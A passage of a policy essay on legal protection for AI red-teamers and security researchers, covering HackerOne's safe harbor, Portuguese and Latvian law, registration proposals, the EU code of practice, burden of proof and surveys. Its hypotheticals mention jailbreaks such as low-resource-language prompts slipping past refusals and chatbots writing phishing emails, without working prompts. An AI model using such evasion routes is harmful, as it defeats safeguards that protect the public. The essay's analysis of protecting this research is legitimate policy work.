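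Under the statement, conduct that may fall outside good faith includes withholding findings until somebody pays, causing unnecessary damage, removing sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product. The last example addresses a commercial worry that is less common in ordinary security research. A rival could send a model thousands of questions, train its own model on the answers and call the exercise an evaluation.

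In its guidance to companies, HackerOne says that neither side alone should decide what counts as good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. The company also should not withdraw protection retroactively once it has applied. Both principles are sensible, but the short statement that companies adopt includes neither, and the guidance names no arbitrator. It is also unclear whether a researcher could enforce them.

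The statement covers only research that people report to the company while its program is active, so someone who tests a model and publishes the results without telling the company is not covered.

Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, while its older safe harbor for traditional security research is on by default in new programs. Once a company opts in, it needs HackerOne's help to turn the AI safe harbor off, which gives researchers some assurance that the company won't withdraw the protection during a dispute.

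There is little evidence that leading developers have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced the framework on January 20, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, but the May 2026 record of that program shows no adoption of the safe harbor. The program also excluded jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asked people to report by email.

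OpenAI went further in inviting safety reports in March 2026, when it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Through a bounty, a company offers to accept reports and perhaps pay for them, but researchers' legal protection still depends on what the company promises about lawsuits.

### Portugal's criminal law

Company promises can't remove the criminal risk, but Portugal reduced it by changing its cybercrime law. Decree-Law 125/2025, published on December 4, 2025, took effect on April 3, 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. The decree mainly implements a European Union cybersecurity directive, but one article exempts certain good-faith research from punishment even without the system owner's permission.

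*A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) lists the conditions researchers must meet. They must act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods and seek no improper financial gain. They must immediately report what they find to the system's owner, whoever holds any affected data and the national cybersecurity authority. They must not disrupt the system, alter data or copy more than necessary. Once the owner fixes the flaw, researchers have 10 days to delete any data they obtained. Belgium has a comparable law with its own reporting deadlines.

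The Portuguese statute also prohibits particular techniques, including flooding a system with traffic, phishing, stealing credentials and installing malware. The reported British plan would instead restrict who qualifies for protection and limit them to scanning. A Portuguese student could go further than scanning and still be protected, if the methods were proportionate and not prohibited.

While the amendment was still a proposal, Joana Bernardo, a lawyer at the Portuguese firm VdA, said it would let people enter a system without punishment if they claimed to be looking for vulnerabilities to disclose responsibly. But the claim alone is not enough, because the researcher also has to act proportionately and meet the reporting duties. An intruder who told nobody would have trouble explaining why.

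The condition about money may cause more difficulty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* describes it as a ban on acting for economic advantage, which sounds broader than Woolslayer's "improper" gain. If the ban is that broad, a freelancer who tests systems in the hope of a bounty might not be protected.

The statute is more useful to AI red-teamers as a model than as immediate protection, because it was written for people who enter computer systems and find vulnerabilities. It should help someone who shows that an AI assistant can be tricked into exposing a company's files. It is much less clear that it applies to someone who gets a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice, or that this person would have committed a cybercrime at all.

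### Living with uncertainty

The main objection, and the starting point of the case for registration, is that researchers who follow all these rules still can't be certain of protection until somebody has judged their case. Supporters of good-faith conditions can reply that uncertainty depends on how the conditions are written as well as when they are checked. Researchers in Portugal can know at the time whether they reported a flaw and avoided the prohibited techniques, but they can be less sure that a court will consider their methods proportionate. Registration can leave similar questions open, as the British plan does.

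Researchers who are unsure can also ask in advance. HackerOne tells them to contact the developer before doing anything that may fall outside its definition, so they wait for an answer only when a test is doubtful. But the developer gives that answer and may prefer that the test never happens.

Many disputes would not reach a court. Abdo and colleagues expect platforms to challenge some projects informally first, and researchers to defend their work then. A clear statute would strengthen the researchers' position. But Abdo and colleagues also describe research that never takes place because people lack the will or the money to risk a lawsuit against a very large company. A good-faith defense would reduce the fear of a lawsuit but not remove it, because researchers might still have to prove the defense in court.

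More precise conditions would further reduce researchers' uncertainty about what the law protects, but they would also exclude some legitimate work. A ban on phishing, for example, is easy to follow, but it would stop a researcher from testing whether an AI system helps employees recognize a fraudulent email.

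## Proposals that combine registration with later review

Longpre and colleagues expect researchers to justify their good faith afterwards, in court if necessary, but in an appendix they also propose that researchers file a form before they begin. The form is meant to prevent account suspensions rather than lawsuits. A developer considering a lawsuit has months to find out what a researcher did, but when a filter flags an account for malware requests, the developer has to decide quickly whether to close it and needs a way to recognize researchers at that point.

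The paper's technical safe harbor, which covers accounts, is weaker than its promise not to sue. The developer promises only "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith research, presumably because any filter will sometimes catch the wrong person. It adds four more specific promises:

- It will not limit research because the research may be against its interests.
- It will run an access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals.
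- It will offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse.
- It will reinstate accounts that it penalized for good-faith research.

The access program is a kind of pre-review, since somebody approves the research before it starts, while the appeal is post-review of a suspension. Longpre and colleagues think an exemption from account enforcement may need review in advance, or at least after an unfair suspension. Appendix C of their paper sketches a way to combine pre-review and post-review.

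### What happens to a flagged account

Researchers first file a form with their name, institution and proof of affiliation, such as an institutional email address. They list the other investigators, the focus and timeline of the research, and the forbidden topics they intend to raise. They also give their API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the developer's service, so that the developer can match a flagged account to a form. Appendix C doesn't require anyone to approve the form before the work starts. Researchers later report flaws through the platform where they filed the form, which links each report to their plan.

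When the company's systems flag an account, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The company looks for a matching form. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
2. If there is a form, the company asks three questions. Does the account belong to a recognized academic or research institution? Do the violations fit the topics and dates on the form? Is there any evidence that the researcher broke the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without warning the company?
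3. If the answers are satisfactory, the account qualifies for an exemption. A company that still has concerns can suspend it anyway, but then contacts the researcher's supervisor or institution and explains why.
4. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an impartial outsider who applies published criteria within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The company can also ask the university whether it stands by the work.

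Suppose a doctoral student is testing whether a chatbot gives advice on self-harm more readily in Zulu than in English, and the developer's filter flags her account. If she hasn't registered, the company can suspend her, however careful she has been. Appendix C describes an appeal only for registered researchers, although the body of the paper would offer one whenever a company suspends public-interest research. She would still be protected from lawsuits, because the legal safe harbor doesn't require registration.

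If a researcher has filed a plan, her university is on the list, and her prompts match the plan, her account stays open. She may never learn that the filter caught her prompts.

The result could change if she noticed that prompts in Zulu also get past the model's refusal to explain bomb-making, and began testing that too. Her prompts would no longer match her form, and the company could treat her like any other customer. Appendix C describes the three questions as "factors", so a company could presumably overlook a small departure, but there is no guidance on how small. She would also risk losing the exemption if she posted a working prompt online before reporting it.

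The company might also have doubts even if she passes every test, perhaps because somebody seems to have stolen her key. It could then suspend her account and write to her supervisor, who might settle the matter with one email. Otherwise she would have to appeal, and the procedure does not restore her access while she waits. A month's delay matters because developers frequently change released models and their safeguards, as Longpre (2024) notes in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal. By the time she won her appeal, the model she was testing might no longer be available.

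The procedure's more basic weakness is that the company makes every decision before the appeal. The company also learns from the forms who is investigating what, and could use that information to prepare its public response or to patch one embarrassing flaw before the study ended. Neither would clearly break the promise not to limit unwelcome research. Researchers could reduce this problem by filing the forms with an outside body that released a form only when the company flagged the account.

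### Approval by universities and nonprofits

Longpre and colleagues also suggest giving developers less control over who gets access. A developer would issue API keys to a university, government body or nonprofit, and that organization would decide which researchers could use them. The developer could trace any misuse to those keys and hold the organization responsible.

The University of Michigan set a precedent in social media research by acting as the trusted intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data. For AI, Longpre and colleagues propose a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that shares computing and other resources with researchers. AI developers already donate credits through it. NAIRR would help choose the first partners, which would include international academic organizations and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and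 MLCommons.

Delegated approval is stricter than the registration form in Appendix C. The form only requires a student to tell the developer what she plans to do, whereas delegated approval requires her university's permission. In return, the developer would not need to know her name or her plan, and its filter could recognize the university's keys from the start. The university would also have much less to lose from her findings than the developer would.

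However, if the university is responsible for all misuse of its keys, it has good reason to refuse the riskiest tests, and even better reason to refuse researchers it doesn't know. Another serious problem, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, is that developers might accept very few partners or exclude the more critical ones. A developer can delegate and still keep some control over access.

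### The list of accepted institutions

Both designs require someone to decide which institutions qualify. This brings back some of the exclusion that Longpre and colleagues criticize in developers' own access programs. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, is the only one of the paper's 23 authors listed without an institution, so he would probably have failed the first test in Appendix C.

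Developers would negotiate the proposed list in advance under NAIRR's guidance. Longpre and colleagues want it to extend beyond famous universities to organizations with a record of trusted research, such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. This would be fairer than a system that favors people with contacts at OpenAI, but it would still leave out freelancers, hobbyists and people between jobs. Longpre said in the 2024 talk that researchers outside the elite were often the ones who feared losing their accounts, and that some also worried about their chances of getting a job at the same companies.

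The procedure may not need the institution test. A company can check whether prompts match a plan, and whether a researcher reported a flaw before publishing it, without knowing where the researcher works. The institution mainly gives the company someone to contact, and a freelancer might meet that need with a verified identity and a referee who knows the work.

The exclusion would also matter less if registration were optional evidence instead of a condition. If someone had not registered, the company would look at what their account had done. Someone who asks the same forbidden question in ten languages, records the refusals and reports the results looks like a researcher whether or not they registered. Registration would still be useful, because a dated plan shows what the researcher intended before any dispute, and it could support a rebuttable presumption of good faith.

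HackerOne likewise advises companies to give legal protection to all good-faith research by default, because tying protection to the acceptance of terms, often when a researcher submits a report, creates doubt about work done earlier. Deciding whether to suspend an account is harder, since the company has to act before it knows all the facts. One compromise would keep registered accounts open during an investigation and allow the company to suspend unregistered ones, provided it restored them promptly once the research proved genuine. Registration would then protect researchers from interruption without being a condition of legal protection. However, hurried moderators might come to treat a missing registration as a sign of guilt.

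### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union combines the two designs differently. The European Commission (2025) published the final text of its code of practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety and security chapter requires developers to admit some outside evaluators and restricts how developers may treat them.

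The developer must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable released model, the version with the fewest safety measures and, where available, the model's written reasoning. It must publish criteria for assessing applications, which can be stricter for the less protected version. The developer is exempt from these requirements for a model it can show is no riskier than an existing safe one.

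Developers that sign promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or for publishing the findings. The promise therefore covers accounts as well as lawsuits. It holds as long as evaluators:

- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- do not intentionally access or use sensitive user data in breach of EU law, and limit and delete any they come across
- do not intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety
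- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the developer's published disclosure procedure.

The word "intentionally" protects evaluators who cause an accident. The disclosure procedure can't let the developer delay publication for more than 30 business days, about half the usual 90 days, unless exceptional circumstances require a longer delay.

The code is more generous than Appendix C to the evaluators it covers, since Appendix C does not provide free access or a less restricted model. But it lets the developer choose the evaluators, with no independent reviewer and no appeal for rejected applicants. The passage also does not specify who decides whether an evaluator has broken a condition.

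The code probably doesn't protect the student who tests a chatbot from her own account. She would meet its broad definition of "independent external", which is having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. But the promise not to retaliate comes right after the rules for admitting evaluators, so it most naturally refers to people the developer has admitted. The code also lists bug bounties and work with independent researchers as possible ways to monitor a model after release, but it doesn't attach the same promise to them.

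The code has separate, stricter rules for outsiders who carry out the evaluations in a developer's formal risk assessment. They need significant expertise in the relevant risk, experience in evaluating models and suitable information security. If the developer can't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, it can proceed without outside evaluators but must take the added uncertainty into account.

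The chapter covers only the largest risks from the most advanced models. Every signatory must consider four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Southen's copyright tests would therefore be a poor fit. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's lead drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations behind it.

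Most of the best-known developers have signed the code. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta or Midjourney. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules began on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This enforcement power gives the promise more weight than an ordinary company policy, although researchers may not be able to enforce the promise themselves.

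### What developers have adopted

No leading developer appears to have adopted Appendix C in full. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor, according to Stanford HAI. Since then, the clearest progress has been in legal promises, such as HackerOne's standard wording, and in programs for people whom developers select.

OpenAI reviews outside red-teamers before they join its network, but the review lacks the independence that Longpre and colleagues wanted. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that OpenAI vets the applicants, commissions the work and decides who gets it. Some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. The network could produce useful tests, but it doesn't protect a researcher who wants to investigate something OpenAI did not ask about.

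In 2024, Cohere, a Canadian developer, already allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks through its API without registration. Its usage policy required testers to report forbidden output immediately and use it only to document the attack. The policy contained no explicit promise about lawsuits.

Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, but not at the other four developers they reviewed. Yet Midjourney had also, as far as they knew, suspended more accounts during public-interest research than any other company. An appeal may not help much when the company that suspended the account also decides the outcome.

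## Who has to prove good faith

An appeal against a suspension settles little until it is clear who has the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, the researcher loses if she must prove that she acted in good faith and wins if the company must prove that she did not. Who has the burden is a separate question from whether good faith is checked before or after testing, though people often assume that registration puts the burden on researchers while good-faith conditions trust them.

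The reported British plan checks researchers' accreditation before testing, but accredited researchers may still have to prove everything else in court. A legislature could instead skip registration and require the prosecutor to disprove good faith.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil claim, the side with the burden of proof only has to show that its version is more likely true than not. The same lower standard usually applies to an accused person who has to prove a defense. Under either standard, the side with the burden loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

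### A test with two explanations

Suppose a freelance tester spends a week getting a chatbot to write phishing emails, using 400 prompts sent from her own account. The developer suspends the account on Friday morning, and she reports the flaw that afternoon. She says she was already drafting the report, but the developer suspects she wrote it because she had been caught. Nobody finds any sign that she sent the emails to a victim.

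Suppose the developer has publicly promised that good-faith testing is authorized, and that forbidden prompting can count as unauthorized access, a question courts have not settled. After hearing all the evidence, the judge finds the two explanations equally likely. The result then depends on which of five arrangements applies.

| Arrangement | Who proves what | Standard | Who loses a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
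| Lack of authorization is part of the offense | The prosecutor (or the developer, in a civil claim) proves that the tester had no permission | Beyond reasonable doubt; in a civil claim, more likely than not | The prosecutor or developer |
| The accused raises a defense | The accused points to some evidence of good faith, and the prosecutor disproves it | Beyond reasonable doubt | The prosecutor |
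| The accused proves a defense | The accused proves good faith | More likely than not | The accused |
| Registration creates a presumption | The researcher shows that the registration covers the test, and the other side disproves good faith | Set by the statute | The other side, if the presumption shifts the whole burden |
| The developer or prosecutor decides | Nobody has a formal burden | Whatever the decision-maker applies | Usually the researcher |

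### When the accuser has the burden

The CFAA follows the first arrangement, so the tester wins if the evidence of good faith is evenly balanced. This is only because the developer's promise made permission depend on good faith, which gives the prosecutor an extra fact to disprove. Without that promise, the court would ask whether she had permission, and a good purpose would not give her permission.

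The same promise helps her less against a contract claim. The developer would use the prompt log to prove that she broke its terms, and she would answer that it had waived them for research like hers. American courts normally require the defendant to prove a waiver, so she could defeat the hacking claim and lose the contract claim on the same evidence.

An amendment to Britain's Computer Misuse Act could also make the researcher's state of mind part of the offense. Under one amendment in CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026), access would not count as unauthorized if the researcher reasonably believed that the system's owner would have consented, had the owner known the circumstances and the reasons. Since the prosecution has to prove that access was unauthorized, it would have to disprove that belief. To do so, the prosecutor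 would cite the developer's usage policy, but a red-teamer could respond with the developer's public invitations to report safety problems.

The second arrangement requires slightly more of the accused, who must produce some evidence of good faith before the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. English law treats self-defense this way. The tester's draft report would probably be enough to raise the issue, and she would again be acquitted if the evidence were evenly balanced. But if she had kept no notes and chose not to testify, she might have no evidence to produce.

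According to Steelwise's *Computer Misuse Act reform is finally on the bill*, the briefing papers for the May 2026 King's Speech leave open whether the prosecution would have to disprove the British government's promised defense once a researcher raised it.

### When the researcher has the burden

The second amendment in the same CyberUp submission puts the burden of proof on researchers, which is odd in a proposal from their own allies. It would give the accused a defense if they "prove that" their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified as being in the public interest. On its ordinary reading, a court would convict the freelance tester if the evidence were evenly balanced.

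English courts do not always read such words literally. In *R v Lambert* (2001), the House of Lords read a similar phrase in a drugs statute as requiring the accused only to raise the issue, because a heavier burden would conflict with the presumption of innocence. A court might do the same here, but a researcher would not know until somebody litigated the point. Parliament could avoid the uncertainty by adding a sentence on who must disprove what.

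The CyberUp Campaign also proposes principles for deciding which actions deserve the defense. The factors are the benefit of the work weighed against its harm, whether the researcher took reasonable steps to limit the harm, and the researcher's honesty, qualifications and professional memberships. Under these principles, a chartered professional would find the defense easier to prove, but a student could still use it. The amendment's wording does not include the principles, so a court would not have to apply them.

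The best argument for putting the burden on researchers is that they know why they ran the test and can easily keep records, whereas a prosecutor has to infer their purpose. But courts will then convict some honest researchers who kept poor records. The rule also lets the state convict someone who, in the judge's view, as likely as not had no bad purpose, which is hard to justify for a chatbot test that harmed nobody.

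Longpre and colleagues appear to accept that researchers must prove good faith, since they expect researchers to justify their actions in court. But their draft promise authorizes compliant research, and whoever brings a CFAA case has to prove the lack of authorization.

### What registration can presume

Registration could move the burden of proof back to the accuser. The freelance tester would get a rebuttable presumption of good faith once she showed that she had filed a plan and kept to it.

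How much a presumption of good faith helps the tester depends on its strength. A strong one makes the developer prove bad faith, so the tester wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. A weak one only makes the developer produce some evidence of bad faith, and the suspicious timing of her report might be enough. She would then have to prove good faith, as she would without the presumption. Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies the weak kind in American federal civil cases unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. A bill that merely said "registered researchers are presumed to act in good faith" might therefore protect them much less than its sponsors intended.

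The presumption also adds little in a criminal case where the prosecutor must already disprove good faith beyond reasonable doubt. It would matter more under a statute like CyberUp's second amendment, in a contract claim, or when a researcher appeals to a developer over a closed account.

Registration also shifts the argument to what the tester's plan covered. Suppose her plan said she would test "phishing emails", and 40 of her 400 prompts asked for a fake bank login page to go with them. She would say the page is part of the same fraud, and the developer would say she never mentioned it. If the developer is right, the presumption covers 360 prompts, and the usual burden of proof applies to the other 40.

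A vaguer plan, such as "testing for fraud", would have covered every prompt but would be weaker evidence of her purpose, since a fraudster could file it too. A very detailed plan would be better evidence, but she would be more likely to depart from it as she learned how the model behaved.

The British proposal, under which researchers would not file a plan, would create similar disputes over its conditions. The Record reports that the government had not addressed how the duty to test in person would apply to an AI agent that tests systems on its own. The Ninth Circuit's view that such an agent is a tool would favor the researcher, but it does not bind British courts.

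### When the developer or prosecutor decides

In the fifth arrangement, nobody has to prove anything to a neutral judge. If the developer's staff find the Friday report suspicious, they can keep the account closed.

The sole-discretion clauses that Meta and Anthropic used in 2024 gave them this power over their legal promises as well. The presumption of good faith in Anthropic's May 2026 terms is weaker than one in a statute because Anthropic also decides whether anyone has rebutted it. Meta's wording dates from March 2024, and researchers should read a company's current terms before relying on either version.

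HackerOne's advice against withdrawing protection retroactively would limit this power if companies followed it. It makes an exception for "clear evidence of bad faith", which seems to require the company to meet a high standard of proof. If so, the advice would protect the freelance tester.

HackerOne weakens the rule against retroactive withdrawal by explaining that the protection never applied if the researcher acted in bad faith. A company that wants to escape its promise can therefore say that the researcher never qualified and deny that it is withdrawing anything. The rule works only if someone other than the company decides whether the protection applied.

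Federal prosecutors have discretion too. Under Justice Department policy, they should decline a case when the evidence shows good-faith research. Evenly balanced evidence would not meet that condition, so a prosecutor could still charge the tester even if the policy's definition of such research covered getting a chatbot to write phishing emails.

If a prosecutor did charge her, the policy would not help her in court. The court would have to decide whether she had permission, as under the first arrangement. She would probably be acquitted because of the developer's promise, but she would still have gone through a prosecution.

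It is also hard to tell how much the policy changed. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) quotes Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco as saying at the time that the department had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith research. Mondaq found it unclear whether prosecutors would approach cases differently. If Monaco was right, researchers were safer before 2022 than they feared, but they still depend on future officials sharing that attitude.

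### What can show intent

The evidence of good faith is often evenly balanced because nobody can observe a researcher's purpose directly. A court or company has to infer it from what the researcher did and recorded.

Notes are most convincing if they predate the dispute and somebody else can confirm the date. The date on the freelance tester's draft report comes from her own laptop, and she could have changed it. If she had emailed the draft to a colleague on Thursday, the main question in her case would be largely settled.

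A prompt report made before any suspension is good evidence of good faith, since few fraudsters draw attention to a flaw they want to use. A late report is weaker evidence of bad faith, because the researcher may have followed a different custom. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers had widely different impressions of whether and when to notify a company before publication. HackerOne's advice to settle disagreements by looking to best practices is less useful here, because AI testing had few settled ones.

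Courts can disagree about what happens after the report, too. bb.lv's *Нашёл «дыру» в системе CSDD и оказался под судом* (2026) describes a Latvian case about ordinary security research. In 2018, the engineer Raimonds Skuruls told the national road traffic agency that he had found a possible flaw in its online services. He said he had spent many hours on it and asked for €1,000. An IT company working with the agency signed a contract that let him send an invoice if its specialists confirmed the flaw, and he then handed over the details. He had also warned that he would go to the media if nobody fixed the problem. The agency's managers went to the police, who detained him for several days.

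One appeal court acquitted Skuruls. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and a regional court convicted him of extortion and fined him €4,290. President Edgars Rinkēvičs pardoned him on September 15, 2026. Rinkēvičs concluded that the public benefit of Skuruls's actions far outweighed the harm, though he did not question the verdict.

A researcher who gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw is also warning that publication will follow. That warning isn't unusual, but it starts to look like a threat when the researcher also asks for money. Red-teamers can reduce this risk by reporting first and asking for money only where the company has advertised a reward.

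Intent is harder to infer in AI testing because the evidence of a flaw can be exactly what a criminal wants. Someone who finds a hole in a customer database can open one record to prove it, while a thief copies the whole database. The freelance tester has to get the chatbot to write a phishing email to prove that it will, and a fraudster would ask for the same email in the same words. The differences between them are mostly outside the prompt, in whether the person tried variations after getting a usable answer, kept a record of the refusals, or sent the email to anyone.

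If an AI agent wrote the 400 prompts, the log shows what the agent tried but may be weak evidence of what the tester wanted. Her instructions to the agent would be better evidence, so she should save them.

The developer usually has the most complete log. A suspension may cut the researcher off from her own conversation history when she needs it to defend herself, so she should keep a copy elsewhere. Deleting other people's data, as Portugal's law requires, also removes some of the proof that she took only a little. She could keep a record of what she deleted and when, without keeping the data.

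### Judging results instead: Latvia's draft

A law could avoid much of this if it made protection depend on what the test did to the system. Latvia's Ministry of Defence published a draft along these lines on July 29, 2026. It would give people general permission to look for flaws in the systems of essential and important service providers and critical infrastructure. According to Jauns.lv's *Pēc skaļās CSDD lietas Latvijā grib legalizēt “ētisko hakeru” darbu*, the ministry complained that organizations often treat a report as an attack, so a well-meaning person who finds a flaw may not report it.

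According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, researchers may access data only as far as they need to find a flaw, and may take only the steps necessary to identify, verify and report it. Those steps must not burden the system disproportionately or endanger its security, data or operation. The ministry's explanatory note refers repeatedly to good faith, but *Policy Pulse* finds no requirement of intent in the rule itself. A court might still infer one, since the permission, as Jauns.lv describes it, covers access for the purpose of finding a flaw.

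Results are easier to prove than motives. If a similar rule covered chatbots, the freelance tester would have a strong case, because the service kept running and nobody lost any data. The judge would not need to decide why she wrote the report on Friday. But a fraudster the developer had stopped that same morning might have an equally strong case.

The rule can also fail careful researchers, who might send a modest number of requests and still crash a fragile server. *Policy Pulse* objects that the draft makes protection depend on outcomes that nobody fully controls, and so protects "the research that turned out fine". HackerOne's *Cyber Security Law of the Republic of Lithuania No. XII-1428* describes a 2021 law that also forbids disrupting the system, but adds a requirement that researchers can control: they must stop searching once they identify a flaw.

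Judging results still leaves the question of who has the burden of proof. The Latvian note makes the researcher responsible and resolves any doubt in the organization's favor. If a server fails during a test and nobody can establish the cause, the researcher is held responsible.

Even a researcher who meets every condition would depend partly on the prosecutor to avoid charges. The explanatory note argues that compliant access would not be a crime, but it does not bind prosecutors or courts, and the draft leaves the Criminal Law unchanged. In June 2026, a month before the consultation opened, Latvian police began criminal proceedings against the security expert Elvis Strazdiņš after he publicly analyzed a breach at the state forestry company.

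*Policy Pulse* suggests adding a requirement of intent and turning the conditions on results into a rebuttable presumption. Presumably an outage would then count against researchers unless they showed they had been careful. This seems better than the draft because it uses the facts that are easiest to prove without making them decisive. It would also suit AI testing, because most tests disrupt nothing and would never trigger the presumption. On September 10, bb.lv's *Две трети жителей Латвии поддерживают идею «белых хакеров»* (2026) reported that the ministry planned to send its amendments to parliament soon.

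The draft would probably not have protected Skuruls, who was convicted of demanding money rather than of accessing the system. In LA.LV's *Vai pienācis “balto hakeru” laiks?*, the lawyer Olavs Cers criticized the draft for offering no reward to people who find flaws. Researchers who want payment would still have to ask an organization that might call the police.

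## Which design deters more legitimate research

Skuruls had found and reported a flaw before the police detained him. It is much harder to count the people who hear about a case like his and decide not to test anything. Both designs deter some of these people. Indirect evidence, mostly from ordinary security research, suggests that having to get a company's permission deters more people than good-faith conditions do, especially people without an institution. A register that accepted everybody might deter even fewer people than good-faith conditions, but there is little evidence on how one would work.

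### How each design discourages testing

Registration delays research even when the application is approved. Suppose a nurse notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin and wants to test it systematically. If approval takes six weeks, the developer may have replaced the model by then. The nurse may also be refused, or may not qualify to apply. Under the reported British plan for security research, only about 300 people would qualify. If the developer runs the register, it would also learn from her application who she is and which flaw she is looking for.

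Good-faith conditions let an independent researcher start testing right away, but she has to guess how somebody will judge the test later and what it would cost to defend herself. Even if she is almost certain to win, she may not risk a legal bill larger than her savings. A company with its own lawyers can take that risk more easily, so this design also favors institutions, even though it excludes nobody.

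Registration and good-faith conditions can discourage different people. A register might reject a nurse who wants to test an AI system, but a permit might allow a professor to do more research if their university won't approve legally uncertain work.

### Interviews about legal risk

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in Britain or the United States, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews covered computer science research generally, including security work and studies of social media, rather than AI red-teaming in particular.

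In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), researchers described dropping projects and avoiding whole subjects. Some had found security flaws and told nobody, which the paper calls stockpiling. In those cases the research went ahead, but the law kept the flaws from being fixed. Three researchers said they had been offered life-changing sums for the flaws they had found and for their silence.

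Participants named contract law as a source of risk far more often than anything else, including the CFAA and the DMCA. AI red-teamers face the same risk. Neither a state register nor a good-faith defense would remove the contract risk if it covered only hacking offenses.

Participants also said that legal threats were disruptive and expensive even when they had little legal basis and nobody followed through. A defense that works only in court does not prevent that disruption and expense, though it might shorten the dispute. One lawyer said that companies often backed down as soon as a lawyer appeared for the researcher. A clear statute would give researchers' lawyers a stronger argument when they respond to such threats.

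Researchers who hired their own lawyers were mostly pleased with them. Their experiences with their institutions' lawyers were more often bad than good, and one participant warned that those lawyers are there to protect the university. This is a problem for proposals that let universities decide who may test a model, because the same lawyers would probably help make that decision.

These interviews are not a fair test of good-faith conditions, because Britain has no such defense and American researchers rely largely on prosecutors' restraint and companies' voluntary promises. Participants' views of the existing partial protections are more informative. Some said the DMCA exemption for security research did not fully remove their worries, and researchers doubted that improvements based on nonbinding guidance would last. A weak good-faith rule probably reassures some people, as Ilona Cohen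 told CyberScoop the Justice Department's policy had, but not the more cautious ones.

Since Park and Thomas chose people who had already experienced legal risk, the interviews can't show what share of all researchers it deters.

### Two surveys

Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues surveyed security researchers for *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017). They invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists and received 110 usable responses. About half of the respondents had feared legal action over their research, and about a quarter had changed or dropped a project because of that fear. About 22% had received a legal threat, but only two people had been defendants in court.

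One respondent wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade." Another's rule was to "always get written consent before doing anything". Judging good faith afterwards can therefore lead nervous researchers to ask for permission anyway, and they then also face the delays and refusals of registration.

The survey predates both *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's policy, so its proportions may be too high for the present. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and colleagues, 2025) describes the risks under the CFAA, the DMCA and terms of service as better understood than before, and in some respects much reduced. People who had been in legal trouble may also have been more willing to respond to the survey.

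In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who answered a public invitation. Of these, 44% said fear of threats had affected their work, but the question covered threats from criminals as well as legal threats. Among respondents who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change anything. Employers sometimes made the decision to retract.

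Some respondents who had never been threatened said they had taken care to stay anonymous. Respondents to the 2017 survey also described publishing findings anonymously or passing them to a journalist. Registration would stop researchers from protecting themselves this way unless an outside body held their names and kept them from the company.

Other interviews suggest that registration may also come at the wrong time. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, spoke to about twenty security researchers, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. Gizmodo quotes the center's conclusion that nearly every documented case of bad treatment involved disclosure. A permit that covered testing but not publication would therefore leave researchers unprotected when they most often get into trouble.

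### What happens when researchers ask first

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also tested what happens when researchers ask for permission. Four established security researchers, two academics and two independents, asked 75 companies to let them look for flaws in a consumer product, such as a printer or a smart toy. They emailed a named employee at each company, usually a technical manager. If nobody replied, three of the four sent a registered letter to the company's lawyers.

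Only 15 companies agreed. Five refused, and another ten replied without ever giving a definite answer. Most of the rest never replied.

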